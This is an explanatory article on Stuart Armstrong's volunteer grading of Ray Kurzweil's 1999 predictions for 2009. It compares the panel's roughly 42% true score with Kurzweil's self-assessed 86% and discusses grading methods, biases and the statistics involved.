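# Stuart Armstrong's grading of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

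## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and the grade he gave himself

In January 2013 Stuart Armstrong published the results of having volunteers grade each of the predictions about 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had written in 1999. The volunteers' marks were 46% false or weakly false and a little over 40% true or weakly true, whereas Kurzweil had graded himself 86% correct.

Kurzweil came to forecasting from engineering. He built the first optical scanner that could read print in any typeface and combined it with a speech synthesizer to make a reading machine for the blind. He holds the US National Medal of Technology. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, attacks Kurzweil's forecasts in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) but calls his genius "beyond dispute".

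Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied humanity's long-term prospects. He posted his results on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He also researched AI forecasting. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) covers five cases, including Kurzweil's book, the Dartmouth conference and John Searle's Chinese Room paper.

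### The 2009 chapter and the law behind it

The book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes the world at four dates: 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil wrote the 2009 chapter in the present tense ("It is now 2009"). It runs through computers, education, disability, communication, economics, politics, the arts, warfare, health and philosophy. A few of its predictions, in shortened form:

- Individuals mainly use portable computers.
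- People dictate most of their text to speech-recognition software.
- Computer-controlled "walking machines" let paraplegics walk and climb stairs.
- Long-distance traffic uses intelligent roads.
- China has become a powerful economic player.

The chapter is based on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) describes it as the claim that the capacity and price-performance of information technologies grow exponentially, along curves smooth enough to extrapolate. A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years. Kurzweil says that the data a given band of radio spectrum can carry has doubled every 30 months since Marconi, which is sixteenfold growth per decade. He says that genetic data has doubled every year since 1990, which is about thousandfold growth per decade. For computing, he claims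 "doubly exponential" growth, meaning that the doubling time gets shorter.

In Kurzweil's proposed mechanism, engineers use each generation of technology to design the next. Every technique eventually reaches its limits, which gives engineers a reason to look for a replacement. When they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, transistors and then integrated circuits continued the curve. Kurzweil counts Moore's law, the doubling of components on a chip every two years, as only the fifth technique on a curve he traces back to the 1890 US census. He limits his law of accelerating returns to information technology and says that nobody can predict which company or technical standard will win.

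The law yields figures such as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 will buy. To predict that students would talk to their computers instead of typing, Kurzweil also had to judge what people would build, buy and accept. A wrong prediction about dictation is therefore evidence against his judgement more than against his curves, and most of the chapter's predictions are closer to this kind.

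In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013), Armstrong argues that expert judgement is generally poor, especially where experts get no quick feedback. Formal models do better, but for something without precedent an expert still has to choose the model. Armstrong thought Kurzweil's record of dated predictions was a better way to judge that choice than comparing his credentials with those of his critics. Kurzweil's later forecasts rely on the same kind of extrapolation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument of his 2005 book, in which he projects hardware forward to reach a technological singularity, a rupture in human history, around 2045. He also expects that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. If he misjudged 2009 from ten years away, his forecast for 2045 deserves less trust, even if his hardware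 projections hold.

Anyone who grades old predictions has to contend with hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been obvious. It can make a successful prediction look trivial. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, one of Armstrong's assessors listed the prediction about China among several that had seemed very obvious, then wondered whether that was only hindsight. Another reader replied that China could have stalled, as Japan had. Hindsight can also make a vague prediction look accurate. Armstrong's instructions to his assessors, in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), include an invented prophecy, "Two mighty towers will fall", which seems to have one meaning after September 2001 but could have meant almost anything in 1999.

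### Two scores from the same book

In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, listed seven of the 2009 predictions that seemed wrong to him. Kurzweil replied with his first score, saying that 102 of the book's 108 predictions for 2009 were correct or essentially correct. In October 2010 he published a full analysis of each prediction, in which he counted 147 and rated 127 of them correct or essentially correct.

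| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| About ten years off | 2 | no such grade |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Correct or essentially correct | 94% | 86% |

The score fell mainly because "partially correct" grew from 3 to 17. The total also grew, and the October analysis shows that deciding what counts as one prediction leaves much room for judgment. Kurzweil splits one sentence about computer games into two predictions, that games surround the player with sight and sound and that a satisfactory environment for touch does not yet exist. He marks both correct, and the second only required something not to happen. Elsewhere he counts near-duplicates separately and grades them differently. He grades the prediction that people create most text by speech "partially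 correct" in the part on computers and "wrong" in the part on education. Armstrong divided the chapter into 172 statements, so the three totals do not measure quite the same thing.

Kurzweil's definition of "essentially correct" changed over time. In January 2010 it covered predictions that would come true within a few years. In October it covered those likely to come true "in the next year or couple of years". In March 2012, in a reply to Forbes that 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reprints at length, he defined it as true by 2010 or 2011. When he first used the label, his grades for old forecasts therefore depended partly on new ones. If predictions with this label aren't counted as correct, the October score is 78%.

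The supercomputer prediction shows how loosely the label could be applied. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 the top machines would match the hardware capacity of the human brain, which he put at 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second. Daniel Lyons of Newsweek called this and a couple of other misses "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek* that IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine, Sequoia. By his figures, Sequoia would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer running in late 2010. An eightfold gap is three doublings, or a delay of a few years on an exponential curve, so "laughably" seems unfair to a forecast made a decade ahead. But IBM planned to start Sequoia up in 2012, which is too late for the definition Kurzweil gave Forbes, and he had already counted the prediction among the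 127.

### Kurzweil's defence

Kurzweil makes three main points in his own favour, and none of them is silly.

Kurzweil first says that he made his predictions for decades, not single years. As he recalls, his critics in the 1990s thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, so he argues that an error of two years doesn't invalidate his picture of the future. He illustrates this with his bet against the software pioneer Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil implies that his own vision was right.

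Armstrong accepted some of this. He gave every prediction two extra years, to the end of 2011, because he suspected that Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format. But the argument works best against someone who said "never", and it fits poorly with Kurzweil's own account of why he began forecasting, which is that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. Rennie uses this point against him in IEEE Spectrum, arguing that a business that had counted on automatic drivers or widespread speech translation arriving on schedule could have been in trouble.

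Kurzweil's complaint about selection is better. He says critics pick out the misses, and he cites one commentator who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones from the whole chapter. Seven doubtful items out of 108 are compatible with a score above 90%. Grading every prediction, or a random sample, would avoid this problem, and Kurzweil is right that his critics had done neither.

Kurzweil also objects to readers who take "personal computer" to mean only products sold under that name. He argues that a phone or a music player qualifies because it is a computer that serves one person. He therefore counts "most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct. His reading has some support, since the original passage describes devices that make phone calls and give directions. He stretches it much further to defend his prediction that people typically have a dozen computers on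 and around their bodies, counting each core of a multi-core processor as a separate computer.

### Three predictions on his own reading

*Clothing and jewellery.* In the chapter, Kurzweil predicts that personal computers will be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marks this correct, citing devices carried in shirt pockets, iPods worn on sleeves, a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, and an Adidas running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole. Even if all of these are personal computers, the devices in pockets and on sleeves aren't embedded in clothing, and the shoe, which does have an embedded processor, was hardly common. If a gadget in a pocket were enough, the prediction would arguably have been true before the book came out. Kurzweil says that portable computers were heavy things carried under the arm when he wrote, but by Rennie's dates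 pocket organisers and early smartphones appeared in the mid-1990s. "False" looks like the better mark, or "weakly false" for a generous reader.

Kurzweil has a stronger case on displays projected onto the eye. The chapter says that people "also" use displays built into eyeglasses, in which a tiny laser projects an image onto the retina, but it does not say that many people do. Kurzweil cites displays by the American firm Microvision and virtual retinal displays used by the US Army's Stryker Brigade. Rennie finds this sort of defence lawyerly, and a reader in 1999 might well have pictured wider use. Still, the prediction claims only that people use such displays, and some did. Rennie can fairly object, however, that Kurzweil holds readers to his exact wording here but asks them to relax it for "embedded".

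*The translating telephone.* The chapter describes a telephone that lets an English speaker talk while a Japanese friend hears Japanese. It says that people commonly use this technology for many language pairs, and that it is a routine capability of a personal computer. Kurzweil concedes that no such product was on sale as of June 2009. By his account, an Arabic translator for phones came out that same month, and a Spanish–English app called Jibbigo followed in October. Jibbigo added Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic in 2010 and briefly topped the iPhone chart in Japan. He grades the prediction "essentially correct", and grades a closely related one, about listening machines that translate for hearing people, "correct". The technology arrived almost exactly on time, which is impressive, but it was not yet in common use for many languages. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* around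 2020 thought that people had begun using translation apps in ordinary conversation only within the previous few years.

For six of the ten disability predictions, all of which he marked correct, Kurzweil's evidence includes a product from a company he had founded or was running, such as a phone that reads print aloud to blind people. These are real successes, but they are weaker evidence of foresight than the others because he was in a position to make them come true.

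### The critics, 2010 to 2012

Before the deadline, a 2009 LessWrong post, *Disappointment in the Future*, shared another forum's list of the predictions with the comment that things were "not looking good".

Rennie's article in IEEE Spectrum is the most careful of the press attacks. He wrote it before seeing the October analysis, so he was disputing the score of 102 out of 108. His main complaint is that Kurzweil's plainly correct statements come with others that are somewhat off. Computers did become lighter and thinner, and technology did play a larger part in schools. But Kurzweil also predicted that pupils would work mainly by voice and stylus while software did the teaching and teachers looked after motivation, which did not happen.

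Rennie's criticism is most damaging on three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers and which the chapter describes as commonly used. Kurzweil had told Anissimov that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. Rennie called them a niche product and cited a 2008 forecast that they would have about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. In his October analysis, Kurzweil narrowed the claim to most chips made for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices and quoted a 6% forecast himself, but he kept the grade at "correct".

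In March 2012 Alex Knapp of Forbes reviewed twelve of the predictions and judged most of them inaccurate. He wrote "not even close" about the one on dictation. Kurzweil replied that people dictated messages to their phones every day and that "text is text". This does not answer the criticism, because the prediction was about the majority of text and Kurzweil had already conceded in 2010 that speech did not account for it. His reply on medicine was better. Knapp had taken "bioengineered" treatments to mean only gene therapy, and Kurzweil reasonably added stem-cell treatments and drugs that target genetic triggers. However, his examples were therapies, while the prediction concerned deaths from cancer and heart disease.

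Knapp could be careless too. He judged the prediction of continued economic expansion "Wrong in every way", a verdict The New Atlantis quotes with relish. But the passage he was grading also said that falling prices had spread beyond computing, and his comment, about the dot-com crash and the financial crisis, does not address this. The magazine adds that Kurzweil cited a detailed report in his defence without mentioning that he had written it. Kurzweil does not identify himself as the author when he introduces the report, but he calls it "my report" later in the same reply, as reprinted by 33rd Square.

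In this exchange, Kurzweil pointed out that he had marked his self-driving car prediction wrong because the technology was still experimental, even though Google's cars had by then driven more than 200,000 miles. He also repeated his objection about selection. Knapp had no good answer to it, because twelve predictions out of 147 cannot establish the overall accuracy rate unless they are a random sample.

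## The trial on ten predictions and the design of the volunteer panel

Armstrong first tried grading the chapter by himself, in a 2012 post on LessWrong. Kurzweil's critics had picked the predictions they wanted to discuss, so Armstrong drew ten at random from the 63 paragraphs of predictions he counted in the chapter. He graded them as true, weakly true, weakly false or false. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and couldn't classify the tenth.

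Armstrong graded the predictions as written, reasoning that if Kurzweil had meant something else, it was Kurzweil's fault for not writing it. He gave no credit for near misses and ignored how hard a prediction had been to make. He was lenient only about dates, allowing the two extra years. He read Kurzweil's self-grading only after finishing his own, and thought Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour.

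A commenter called satt judged the same ten paragraphs without researching them and before looking at Armstrong's verdicts. The table shows both sets of verdicts alongside the grades Kurzweil gave himself in October 2010 for nine of the ten. It shortens the predictions, which Rad Geek People's Daily's *Claim Chowder* (2009) reprints in full.

| No. | Prediction | Armstrong | satt | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
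| 5 | Cables are disappearing as computer components go wireless | Weakly true | False | Correct |
| 7 | People dictate most text, and the software beats human transcribers | False | False | Partially correct |
| 8 | Spoken interfaces are everywhere, often with animated characters | Weakly true | False | Partially correct |
| 18 | Computers are central to education, though schools lag | True | Weakly true | Correct (both parts) |
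| 20 | Students have very light tablets and use them by voice and stylus | Weakly false | False | Four parts: essentially correct, partially correct, wrong, correct |
| 26 | Cheap palm-sized machines read books, signs and displays to blind people | True | False, with a question mark | Correct (both parts) |
| 29 | "Walking machines" let paraplegics walk and climb stairs | True, but late | True enough | Correct |
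| 44 | Long-distance traffic uses intelligent roads | False | False | Wrong |
| 48 | An underclass persists, stable in size and politically neutralised | Both weakly true and weakly false | False | Correct (first two sentences) |
| 53 | Virtual experiences are the most popular digital entertainment after music, images and films | Weakly false | False | – |

satt put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20%, mainly because satt required every part of a paragraph to be basically right. Armstrong would give "weakly true" if most of it held up. The difference matters a lot for long paragraphs. If a paragraph makes three independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 34%. satt accepted that Kurzweil would score higher sentence by sentence. Another commenter preferred satt's method, on the grounds that the parts of a prediction have to be true together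 to support Kurzweil's larger thesis. Armstrong replied that he had thought he was being too harsh, and took the disagreement as a sign of how subjective the grading was.

Some of satt's doubts came from not knowing about a product. satt knew of no handheld device that could reliably read signs aloud, but Kurzweil's company had sold a phone-based reader since 2008 that, he says, reads signs and cash machine displays. Armstrong found such products for about $600 and doubted that they could read most signs. satt was also about to mark the prediction about walking machines false until a link from Armstrong showed that they existed. Assessors who have never heard of a niche product will tend to mark a prediction about it false, which is unfair to Kurzweil because his predictions are often about such products.

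Kurzweil defended the claim in paragraph 48 about a stable underclass by citing the US poverty rate, which averaged 13.75% in the 1990s and 12.52% in the following decade. Poverty is a reasonable measure, but he chose it after the figures were known. Armstrong pointed out that the underclass had grown when measured by relative income and shrunk when measured by educational attainment, and he refused to average the two and call it stable. He thought that if Kurzweil had named a measure in 1999, the prediction would probably have turned out false.

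Kurzweil's own grades suggest that the ten paragraphs drawn were less accurate than his average. He rated only three of his 147 predictions wrong, and two of them, on intelligent roads and on students creating most text by speaking, are in these paragraphs. The grades in the table cover 14 of his predictions. He rated nine of these (64%) correct or essentially correct, compared with 86% for the whole chapter. Armstrong skimmed the other paragraphs and thought his own proportions looked about right for them too, but ten is a small sample.

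### What ten verdicts can establish

Armstrong used a probability calculation to allow for the small sample. Let *p* be the chance that any one of Kurzweil's predictions is true. Armstrong started from a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any grading. If five predictions are true and five false, the probability of that result is proportional to *p*^5(1 − *p*)^5. If six are true and four false, it is proportional to *p*^6(1 − *p*)^4. Paragraph 48 could go either way, so he gave the two cases equal weight and added them:

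*p*^5(1 − *p*)^5 + *p*^6(1 − *p*)^4 = *p*^5(1 − *p*)^4

The sum simplifies because (1 − *p*) + *p* = 1. The unclassifiable paragraph therefore has no effect, and the result is the same as for nine paragraphs, five true and four false. The mean of this distribution is 6/11, or about 54.5%.

Kurzweil's figure of 127 out of 147 is near the 99th percentile, so given these verdicts, the chance that his true rate is that high is about 1% or less. Armstrong then changed verdicts in Kurzweil's favour to see how many he could change before this result no longer held.

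| Verdicts changed | Distribution proportional to | Mean | Percentile of Kurzweil's 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *p*^5(1 − *p*)^4 | 54.5% | 99th |
| 53 becomes true | *p*^6(1 − *p*)^3 | 63.6% | 96th |
| 48 also becomes true | *p*^7(1 − *p*)^3 | 66.7% | 94th |
| One more false verdict becomes true | *p*^8(1 − *p*)^2 | 75% | 81st |

With three changes, Kurzweil's rate has nearly a one in five chance of being at least 86%, so the result is no longer strong evidence against him. Changes against Kurzweil matter just as much. If we take satt's verdicts and count paragraphs 18 and 29 as true, the same method gives a mean rate of 25%. The choice of grader therefore moves the estimate by about 30 percentage points, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

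It also assumes that the predictions succeed or fail independently. Paragraphs 7, 8 and 20 all depend on speech recognition coming into mass use, so they partly repeat the same prediction. Ten linked predictions are weaker evidence about Kurzweil's skill than ten independent ones, so the percentiles are probably too extreme. Armstrong offered another reading, in which *p* is the share of the 63 paragraphs that are true. Random sampling is then enough, if we treat 63 as a large number. But the result then applies only to the chapter and doesn't show how far to trust Kurzweil's other forecasts.

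The main reservation is that Armstrong's verdicts are on whole paragraphs, while the 86% figure is for smaller predictions.

Kurzweil graded every part of eight of these paragraphs, but he rated every part correct or essentially correct in only four of them. By his own marks, he would therefore score well below 86% on this sample if a paragraph counted as correct only when all its parts did.

Armstrong still called a rate of about 54% excellent, since a prediction usually has more ways to be false than true and the decade included the September 11 attacks and a deep recession. A commenter replied that Kurzweil was forecasting his own industry, where products often take more than four years to develop and insiders hear about them early.

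### Recruiting the panel

In his call for volunteers, *Checking Kurzweil's track record* (Armstrong, 2012), Armstrong wrote that one person's opinions couldn't be trusted and that his sample had been small. Splitting the chapter into 172 statements removed much of the disagreement with satt over how to grade partly correct paragraphs. He then recruited on LessWrong and Reddit's futurology forum, asking people how many statements they would grade, and many offered to do ten or twenty.

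Only nine of the eighteen volunteers finished the job. Armstrong's readers didn't find this unusual, and one mentioned that the charity evaluator GiveWell had lost about 80% of its volunteers. Still, people who finish a tedious job may differ from those who give up. These nine might have been either keener on Kurzweil or keener to prove him wrong.

*Assessing Kurzweil* reports that each assessor received the numbers 1 to 172 in a separate random order and worked down the list, so even someone who stopped after ten statements had marked a random ten rather than the ten that looked easiest or silliest. The panel produced 531 marks, an average of 59 per assessor. The least active assessor marked ten statements, while the most active, Olivia Schaefer, marked all 172 and supplied almost a third of the panel's marks.

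Armstrong found three slips in the order: assessors marked statement 36 instead of 38, marked 162 instead of 172, and skipped 75. He kept these marks because the slips were rare and looked accidental. Three slips in 531 marks could hardly change the result.

The assessors researched each statement themselves and marked it from 1 to 5: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false, false. The "cannot decide" option was new. Assessors could choose it because they found no good evidence or because the statement seemed as true as it was false, and the mark alone doesn't show which. Written comments might have explained the choice, but only about a quarter of the marks came with any.

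### The seven instructions

1. *Use the situation up to 2011, in the United States unless the statement names another place.* The two-year grace period was Armstrong's concession to Kurzweil's round dates, and it also spared assessors some digging into the past. It could matter a good deal. In the trial, Armstrong's case for paragraph 8 rested on the voice assistant Siri, which launched in February 2010, and he judged the walking machines too late for 2009. Without the extra years, his five true verdicts might have been three. A commenter objected that when everyone expects a technology to arrive eventually, getting the date right is the only impressive part. That is a fair point about wireless gadgets, but less so about walking machines.

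2. *A prediction should allow someone to profit from it.* Assessors had to ask whether a person who believed the statement in 1999 could have made their life better than a person who didn't. Armstrong wanted to exclude predictions that turned out brilliantly right but that nobody could have understood beforehand.

3. *Decide what unclear terms mean.* Armstrong called this perhaps the most important part of the job. Kurzweil often writes "many", "most" or "routinely", and assessors had to work out what a reader in 1999 would have pictured. This is sensible, but it also means that two careful assessors could agree on all the facts and still give different marks.

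4. *Give no benefit of the doubt for ambiguity.* Armstrong illustrated this rule with his prophecy about the two towers. It is the instruction most at odds with Kurzweil's self-grading, and it probably accounts for part of the difference between the scores.

5. *Mark only the statement in question.* Assessors could use the neighbouring statements for context, but not mark them together. If one statement forecasts an attack and the next gives the number of deaths, the second is false if the number is wrong, even if the attack happens. The rule can also help Kurzweil. His remark that local roads are still mostly conventional counts as true by itself, although the intelligent highways it was qualifying never appeared.

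6. *Don't penalise triviality.* Assessors were judging accuracy, not difficulty, and Armstrong gave "Computers will get faster" as an example of a true prediction. This may seem to conflict with the test of profit. But that test compares a believer with a disbeliever, and someone who had bet against faster computers in 1999 would have done badly. The rule protects Kurzweil from hindsight bias, at the cost of letting easy predictions raise his score.

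7. *Follow the random order.* Assessors could mark more statements than they had promised, as long as they kept to their list. Otherwise they might have drifted towards the statements that interested them. The order didn't matter for anyone who planned to mark all 172.

### The Youtopia group

Malo Bourgon organised a separate grading on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. Armstrong thought about five people took part. They chose which statements to grade and left out the fifth and seventh instructions. Nobody could overwrite an existing mark, but anyone could add a second opinion in another column, whether or not it agreed with the first. The group gave 171 first marks and 33 second opinions.

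The volunteers chose which statements to mark, but together they covered the whole chapter except for one statement, so they couldn't distort the result by avoiding the predictions Kurzweil got right. Their choices did affect who marked each statement. Most statements had only one mark, so a harsh or generous volunteer who took on a large share would have had a large effect. The second opinions are also weaker evidence than two marks from the panel, because the second volunteer could presumably see the first mark.

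Dropping the fifth instruction may have lowered Kurzweil's score, because a volunteer who had just marked a prediction false might also mark down the sentences that elaborated on it. The missing statement, number 20, said that spoken interfaces are frequently combined with animated personalities. Armstrong didn't know why it was missing. It would probably have counted against Kurzweil, but one mark among more than 200 makes almost no difference.

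### Blinding and controls

The assessors knew whose predictions they were marking. Armstrong argued in his call for volunteers that he couldn't find enough people who followed technology but didn't know Kurzweil's predictions. Several readers doubted this. One said they had never heard their friends, mostly graduate students, mention Kurzweil. Another suggested recruiting through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and excluding anyone who knew too little about technology or too much about Kurzweil.

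Armstrong said he would look into Mechanical Turk, but he expected assessors to discover the source as soon as they searched for evidence. He also thought a semi-famous name would attract volunteers. The first is a good reason not to hide Kurzweil's name, though it doesn't rule out the partial remedy one reader proposed, which was to ask assessors, for each statement, whether they thought Kurzweil had written it. Armstrong planned to ask only about their general familiarity with him.

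Knowing that the predictions were Kurzweil's could have raised or lowered the marks, since admirers would read a vague statement more generously than sceptics would. The comments under *Checking Kurzweil's track record* suggest that scepticism had the stronger effect. One person who offered to mark ten statements found Kurzweil's 2005 book "utterly, comprehensively wrongheaded" and expected few of the predictions to come true. Another reader declined to take part, partly because of a mildly negative view of Kurzweil's forecasting. Armstrong wrote in the thread that he was "really not impressed" by Kurzweil's self-assessment, then added that he shouldn't comment yet. Volunteers who saw this, or who had read about his trial, had some idea of what he expected.

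The panel also had no control for people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown. A commenter on the 2012 trial, who had also asked for blinded raters, proposed giving some people Kurzweil's statement and others its opposite, such as "Technology X will not be ubiquitous". If 45% of the first group and 65% of the second called their version true, the total would be 110%. Consistent judgement should produce no more than 100%, so some people must be agreeing too readily. The commenter expected a total above 100% because experiments with horoscopes and psychic readings had found similar effects.

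This flaw would have raised Kurzweil's score, so it works against the likely effect of the lack of blinding. It was probably smaller here than with horoscopes, because the assessors had to look for evidence and were told not to be generous. Neither flaw seems likely to explain the gap of about 40 percentage points between the panel's score and Kurzweil's own, but either could matter for a smaller question, such as whether he got slightly more or less than half right.

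A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* later suggested a different control, marking another forecaster on the same scale. The reader proposed Joseph McMoneagle, who claims to see the future by "remote viewing" and published a book of dated predictions in 1998. He predicted that the average computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory, and that a cure for most cancers would arrive within ten years. Marking his book would have provided a comparison for the panel's percentages, though it wouldn't have removed any bias about Kurzweil.

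## What the volunteers' marks showed

The panel's marks split almost evenly, with slightly more on the false side. Armstrong and colleagues give the count for each point on the scale:

| Mark | Number | Share of the 531 marks |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27.5% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15.4% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 10.9% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 13.7% |
| False | 172 | 32.4% |

The volunteers gave 228 marks of true or weakly true (42.9%) and 245 of false or weakly false (46.1%). Armstrong gives the first share as 42%, apparently because he rounded the shares for true and weakly true down before adding them. The number of false marks is the same as the number of statements, 172, by coincidence.

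Leaving out the 58 undecided marks raises the true share to 48.2%. Counting them all as true raises it to 53.9%, the highest possible figure. That is still far below 86%, but it means Armstrong goes slightly too far in *Assessing Kurzweil* when he writes that Kurzweil "certainly can't claim an accuracy above 50%".

Borderline cases don't explain the disagreement with Kurzweil either. About 60% of the marks were plain "true" or plain "false". Kurzweil rated 2% of his predictions wrong, while 32% of the panel's marks were plain "false". He graded 20 of his 147 predictions (14%) "partially correct" or "wrong". Even if assessors had marked all of those false, nearly a fifth of the panel's marks would still be plain "false" for predictions Kurzweil had graded correct or essentially correct. This assumes that his list and Armstrong's are comparable, which is only approximately true.

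### Differences between the assessors

The assessor who marked all 172 statements supplied 32% of the panel's marks, so the pooled percentages, which count every mark equally, could largely reflect that person's standards. Armstrong checked this by calculating the percentages for each assessor and averaging them. The results changed by only about one percentage point.

We can use the difference between the pooled share and the per-assessor average to estimate how unusual the busiest assessor was. That person's marks count for 32.4% of the pooled share but only 11.1% (one ninth) of the per-assessor average. If their share of "true" marks differed from the average of the other eight by *d* points, switching methods would move the result by about 0.213*d*, so a move of one point means *d* is about 4.7. The busiest assessor was therefore probably within about five points of the others' average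 in each category, unless the more active of the other eight were also systematically harsher or kinder.

The nine may still have disagreed with each other, since a generous assessor and a harsh one cancel out in either kind of average. satt, who had graded the trial paragraphs, looked quickly through the raw marks soon after Armstrong released them, without calculating anything. satt's first impression was that the panel members disagreed more than the Youtopia volunteers did on the 33 statements that had second opinions. But satt added that disagreement may be easier to notice when a statement has three or more marks, and the panel averaged about three per statement.

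### The Youtopia group's harsher marks

The Youtopia group gave 204 marks, of which 30% were true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues give this result less weight because the marking "wasn't blinded or randomised". But the panel also knew whose predictions it was marking, so the lack of blinding isn't a reason to give the Youtopia marks less weight than the panel's.

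Randomisation is a real but limited difference, since the Youtopia volunteers covered almost the whole chapter between them. The 33 second opinions can't explain much of the gap. Even if none of them had been "true" or "weakly true", those two grades would make up about 36% of the first marks.

The remaining explanations for the 13-point gap are the missing instruction about marking each statement separately and the individual standards of the roughly five graders. A gap that size is not surprising with so few graders, since Armstrong and satt had differed by about 30 points on the same ten paragraphs. The panel's result is better, but nine different people could easily have produced a figure several points away from 43%.

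### Easy statements and split sentences

One assessor marked Kurzweil's prediction about intelligent roads false but marked his next sentence, which said local roads would still be conventional, true. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, this assessor asked why Armstrong had counted them as two predictions. Kurzweil got one out of two this way, but would have received no credit, or at best partial credit, if they had been counted as one.

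Another reader defended the split. "A, though B" asserts both A and B, and either can be true without the other. In "A, because B", A depends on B, so a forecaster who was wrong about B would arguably be penalized twice. A third reader accepted the logic but replied that it ignored how people talk. Saying that intelligent roads are used mainly for long journeys already implies that local roads are ordinary, so the second sentence adds almost no information. This seems right, and in 1999 the second sentence amounted to a prediction that nothing would change.

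If 17 of the 172 statements are of this kind and the assessors marked them all true, removing them would lower the true share from 43% to about 37%. The actual number is hard to determine because people disagree about which statements were easy. The same assessor conceded that it might have been impressive to predict that nanoengineering would not yet be a practical technology, but a different reader called this quite obvious. A commenter who had shared an office with the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had the impression that people in 1999 expected something huge from the field. Another reader replied that enthusiasts expected this but professional chemists didn't.

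The readers also argued at length about China. One pointed out that it was already the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999 and was growing faster than the six larger ones. Kurzweil says its rise "was not so clear" when he made the prediction. A reader who suspected hindsight bias suggested that anyone who found Chinese growth obvious should bet on its exceeding 5% a year for another decade. The reader who had called the growth obvious expected it to continue but wouldn't bet on the rate.

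The assessor who raised the problem concluded that the true share is useful only for comparison with Kurzweil's self-grading, and shouldn't be used to decide how far to trust him. The comparison is sensible because both lists contain the easy predictions, which raise both scores and so can't explain the gap between them. Ruling out the other use is a little strict, but anyone who judges Kurzweil by the 43% should remember that it includes easy predictions, such as the one about local roads.

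### Predictions that stand or fall together

One commenter imagined four statements, the last three of which can be true only if the first is. If the first comes true, the forecaster can count four successes. If it fails, all four are false, but the forecaster might count them as one mistake. If five of ten such groups come true in full and five fail, marking every statement gives a score of 20 out of 40, or 50%. The score rises to 20 out of 25, or 80%, if each failed group counts as one mistake.

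So counting alone could produce a large gap, but Kurzweil doesn't seem to have gained that much from it. His October 2010 list has 25 fewer predictions than Armstrong's. Even if all 25 were false statements that he had merged into others, removing them would raise the share the panel marked true only to about 50%. To gain much more, he would also have needed to divide his successes more finely than Armstrong did.

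Kurzweil's predictions are far from independent, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer his skill from the score. Another commenter pointed out that a forecaster can predict Moore's law once, or split that into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and the software that runs on them. At the extreme, someone could predict computer performance for each of 1,000 consecutive minutes, and nearly all of those predictions would succeed or fail together. Kurzweil's predictions are less closely linked than that.

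If *n* outcomes have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent outcomes. With an illustrative correlation of just 0.05, 172 statements are equivalent to about 18 independent outcomes. The panel's marks are therefore decent evidence about how the 2009 chapter turned out, but much weaker evidence about how Kurzweil's next set of predictions will do.

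### Better than chance?

Armstrong wrote that even a true rate of 30% was "much higher" than chance. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, he replied that his comparison was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied and ambiguous for a base rate. The ones he looked at seemed quite specific, such as Kurzweil's prediction that people would be harvesting unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain.

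Doing better than random sentences about 2009 is a very low bar, even though such a sentence would rarely be as specific as Kurzweil's predictions and also right. As one commenter noted, any non-expert would beat random predictions just by knowing that the Earth will stay in orbit around the sun. Someone else suggested measuring the complexity of each prediction in bits, and another person replied that "it will rain in Oxford at some point this year" is very complex by that measure but hardly impressive.

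A rival forecaster would make a better comparison. One reader remembered reading the book in high school when it came out and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the copy. Those notes would be free of hindsight bias, but comparing Kurzweil's predictions with them would still understate his achievement, because agreeing with a prediction is easier than thinking of it. Many people were discussing nanotechnology in 1999, so a forecaster only had to decide whether it would arrive, but far fewer would have thought of networked computers in jewellery.

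Mullins (2018), for example, calculated a baseline in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. This study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast had three years' leeway each way. To calculate the baseline, which was the success rate of a random guess, Mullins assumed that forecasts looked between 1 and 36 years ahead and that events could fall within a 59-year period.

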